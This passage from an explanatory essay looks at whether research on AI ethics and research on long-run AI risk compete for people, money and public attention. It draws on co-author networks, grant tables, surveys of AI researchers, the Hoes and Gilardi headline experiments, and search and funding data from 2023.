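They also stressed how few people connect the two fields. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. When the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration has little to do with safety or ethics and probably arises because a few people write many papers. The distance between the fields is better evidence of a divide. A chain of five links or fewer connected 16.9% of pairs of safety and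 ethics researchers, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled.

Roytburg and Miller suggested that two complaints keep the fields apart. One is the familiar argument about distraction, and the other is that ethics researchers often call for goals such as justice or inclusion in terms too general for an engineer to build into a system. Their study did not test either explanation.

It also did not test whether either field crowded out the other, which would require following individual researchers over time. Two fields that share no authors can both grow by recruiting new people, and one of two closely connected fields can shrink while the other expands, so the degree of separation doesn't show whether displacement occurred. Separation may even count slightly against displacement, since fields that draw on different people have less to compete for. The many mixed authors also count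 against it, because they had the skills for either subject and published on both. But all of this describes the years since 2020, and researchers in 2015 may have behaved differently.

### Two sets of donors

Within two years of the 2015 grants, near-term ethics had its own, larger fund. In January 2017 the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the Omidyar Network, an investment group set up by the founder of eBay, each promised $10 million to the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund. The Knight Foundation added $5 million, and two other donors gave $1 million each. The MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center were the fund's main academic partners.

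| Announced | Donors | Recipients | Amount | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy | 37 research teams | $7.1 million | Both |
| August 2016 | Open Philanthropy | Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5.6 million | Long-run |
| January 2017 | Hoffman, Omidyar Network, Knight Foundation and others | Ethics and Governance of AI Fund | $27 million | Near-term |
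| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million | Long-run |
| January 2019 | Open Philanthropy | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown | $55 million | AI policy and national security |
| March 2019 | Amazon and the National Science Foundation | Fairness research | Up to $20 million | Near-term |

The total of the second-to-last column would not show which concern had more money. The table leaves out ordinary university funding and salaries, and companies such as Microsoft and Google employed many of the people who did the best-known work on deployed systems. The labels are also rough. The grant to OpenAI supported the laboratory's general work and came with a board seat for Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, who wanted to influence its approach to safety. The largest grant in the table came from a donor with long-run concerns but paid largely for near-term research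 at the Georgetown centre, on subjects such as computer chips, skilled workers and military uses of AI.

Funding for both AI ethics and long-run AI risk grew between 2015 and 2019, but growth alone doesn't show whether either drew money from the other. The donors' identities are better evidence. Open Philanthropy gave because of its concern about catastrophic risks, while the Knight Foundation is best known for supporting journalism. Neither seems likely to have given the same money to the other cause. This fits Seth Baum's argument that work on long-run AI risk competes for money mainly with work on other catastrophic risks.

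Hoffman is the clearest exception. He was among those who pledged money to OpenAI when it opened in December 2015, and about a year later he became one of the two largest donors to the ethics fund. Nothing he announced at the time suggests that he cut one gift to pay for the other. The two would have competed if he had set aside a fixed sum for AI, but a donor who becomes interested in AI may instead give more to the subject as a whole.

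### What AI researchers wanted

Surveys of AI researchers give some idea of how they would have set priorities. In 2016, Katja Grace and her colleagues sent a survey to everyone who had published at NIPS or ICML in 2015, and they reported the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018). *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 survey of a similar sample. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and another team, 2024) reports a much larger survey.

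| Year of the survey | Researchers who replied | Share who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 48% |
| 2019 | 524 | 68% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 70% |

The trend combines support for research on long-run risks and on present harms, so it doesn't show which of the two respondents preferred. The 2016 questionnaire defined safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI rather than improving its abilities. Its examples included research on long-term existential risk, work on making systems easier to understand, and policy research on spreading AI's benefits. A respondent who cared only about risk scores in court could therefore have asked for more safety research.

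Another question in the 2016 survey was about the long run, and presented Russell's argument that a highly capable system with a slightly wrong objective could bring about outcomes nobody wants. About 70% of those who answered thought this was at least a moderately important problem. But 63% considered it less valuable to work on at the time than other problems in AI, while only about 8% considered it more valuable and the rest equally valuable. Most respondents therefore accepted the problem but preferred to leave it for later. Because the comparison was with other AI problems in general, the answers don't show whether respondents would have chosen to work on fairness instead.

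Many respondents to the 2023 survey held both concerns. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. 86% thought that the use of AI to spread false information, for example through fake videos, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% thought the same about AI making economic inequality worse.

All three surveys had low response rates, roughly 15% to 21%, and people with strong views about AI may have been more likely to reply. The surveys do not directly test whether near-term work crowded out long-run research, or the reverse. But they make it less plausible that fairness research displaced long-run research by persuading AI researchers that safety research in general was a waste of effort. Fairness research grew quickly between 2016 and 2019, and support for safety research, broadly defined, rose over the same period.

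### Headlines about extinction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used experiments to test one direction of the distraction argument, that news about long-run risk makes people less concerned about present harm. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, they produced the first systematic data on this question.

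The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi ran three online studies in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. In each study, one group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone between newspapers would not affect the answers.

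Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the ratings. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so some results were likely to look statistically significant by chance. The adjusted p-value corrects for this, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

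| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
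| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised concern about existential risk, so participants had evidently taken them in. Only one result suggests that they distracted people from immediate harm. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harm 0.42 points lower, with an adjusted p-value just above the usual threshold. The third study was larger and did not reproduce the drop. Its p-values also imply fairly narrow margins of error, which make a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely for any of the three ratings of immediate harm.

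Participants also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and thought immediate harm more likely, whichever headlines they had read. The University of Zurich quoted Hoes as saying that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

That conclusion is reasonable for opinions, but participants rating dangers don't have to divide a scarce resource, since they could give every danger a ten. The first two studies also asked people to rank outcomes, which forces a choice, but the article's main results cover only the ratings. The effect of five headlines on answers given in the same session may also differ from that of years of news coverage.

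Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, responded to the study by drawing a similar distinction between distraction in individual opinions and distraction among the coalitions that influence policy. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes him as admitting that he "was wrong about the distraction argument" and saying he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought the fear about coalitions had not come true either, because campaigners for AI safety and for AI ethics had benefited from each other's efforts since 2023, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

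### Searches, followers and grants in 2023

The wave of warnings in spring 2023 let researchers look beyond surveys for signs that long-run worry distracts from near-term work. If it does, near-term work should have lost attention and money once extinction was in the news. One analysis from the end of that year examined Google searches, Twitter followers, grants and policy. Like the experiments, it tested the effect of long-run worry on near-term concern.

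For the searches, it used data from January 2022 onwards and a simple model of what makes people look up a topic such as algorithmic bias:

interest in the topic = a + b × interest in existential risk + c × interest in AI generally + other causes

The number b is the effect of interest, and a negative b would mean that attention to existential risk reduced attention to the topic. But the estimate is correct only if the "other causes" are unrelated to whatever else drives interest in existential risk. A Senate hearing on both subjects would break this assumption, because it would send people to search for both at once. Then b could be positive even if existential risk was taking some attention from the topic.

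The analysis covered fourteen topics, critics and organisations. For ten of them, interest in existential risk had an effect on searches too small to distinguish from zero. Among the other four, when that interest rose by one standard deviation (a typical fluctuation), searches for "copyright" fell by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1, while searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 and those for Emily Bender by 0.4. The critics may have gained attention because journalists wanted someone to answer the warnings. The analyst, who worked in AI governance and felt closer to the long-run side, conceded that the evidence was weak and that the model left out causes that probably matter.

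Prominent critics, including Bender and Meredith Whittaker, also gained Twitter followers at least as fast during and after the months of heavy coverage as before. This doesn't show that the coverage helped them, since the release of ChatGPT had made everyone who wrote about AI more visible.

Grants are closer to a scarce resource. The Ford and MacArthur foundations are among the main funders of organisations that work on present harms, and in 2023 both gave more to groups they already funded or began funding new ones. The table converts some repeat grants to yearly amounts because they ran for different lengths of time.

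| Recipient | Foundation | 2021 grant, per year | 2023 grant, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | Ford | $114,000 | $443,000 |
| Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by Timnit Gebru | Ford | $333,000 | $550,000 |
| AI for the People | MacArthur | $100,000 | $175,000 |

In November 2023, ten American foundations announced plans to give more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. The figures are evidence against the early loss of funding that critics such as Buolamwini feared at the time. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, though, so some of these decisions may predate the warnings, and a few recipients cannot represent the whole field.

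The policy evidence is mixed. President Biden's order of October 2023 set reporting rules for very capable models, but it also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and jobs. The international summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park the next month supports the critics more. Three of its four discussions of risk were about extreme dangers, and only one was about democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said other international bodies and national governments were already handling present harms. Britain probably would not have held a summit on fairness if it had not been worried about extreme dangers, so the agenda probably did not take time from such a meeting.

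Press coverage from before the warnings is of little use as a baseline. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* found 3,047 articles from 2020 on the ethics of AI. The most common topics included new European policy, Google's dismissal of Gebru and IBM's exit from face recognition. Superintelligence was not among the top five, but the search used words such as "fairness", "privacy" and "accountability", which favour articles on present harms.

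### The untested direction

No published study appears to have tested whether, conversely, attention to near-term harm reduces concern about long-run risk or the resources for it. A reader made this point in a comment on the LessWrong post about the Zurich experiments. Even if reading about extinction doesn't make people worry less about biased software, reading about biased software may lead them to conclude that AI is too crude to threaten anyone's survival.

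In Hoes and Gilardi's study, one group read headlines only about immediate risks, and participants in every group rated existential risks. The main text doesn't include an estimate of how those headlines changed the ratings, but the data are public, so another researcher could calculate it.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an Australian-led experiment that Tabi Ward ran for her honours thesis, with 1,794 participants from the United States, Britain and Australia. Each person read one short story about a danger such as biased face recognition, fake videos, a harmful chatbot or the design of chemical weapons. Every story increased concern about AI risks, and stories about a single victim increased it more than stories with statistics. If concern about one AI danger spreads to others, near-term stories might raise long-run concern too. But the experiment measured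 concern about AI risks as a whole, which could rise even if worry about extinction fell.

Some people with long-run concerns are relying on attention to present harms to help reduce long-run risks too. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The researchers, who work for communications and policy organisations, recommended campaigning on everyday harms to create public demand for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks. They did not test whether such campaigns would lead to those rules. A parent who demands safer chatbots for children may be satisfied once companies provide them, and never ask for limits on far more capable systems.

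Surveys of about 2,000 people in each of five countries suggest that concerns about AI compete for attention with other subjects more than with each other. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. A story about a chatbot that harmed a teenager may therefore draw attention away from the economy or a war without reducing attention to long-run risk from AI.

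Some people still argue that near-term work harms long-run safety. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* makes an exception to its own title, arguing that the association with AI ethics has made the word "safety" unwelcome in the Trump administration and to many in Congress, including people who will listen to arguments about existential risk. This harm would be to reputation and would not require any money or staff to move. The post's evidence is the writer's impression of Washington. One reader suggested that people who see present harms as the real problem might also draw funding and talent away from alignment research and technical governance, but did not name a grant or researcher that had moved.
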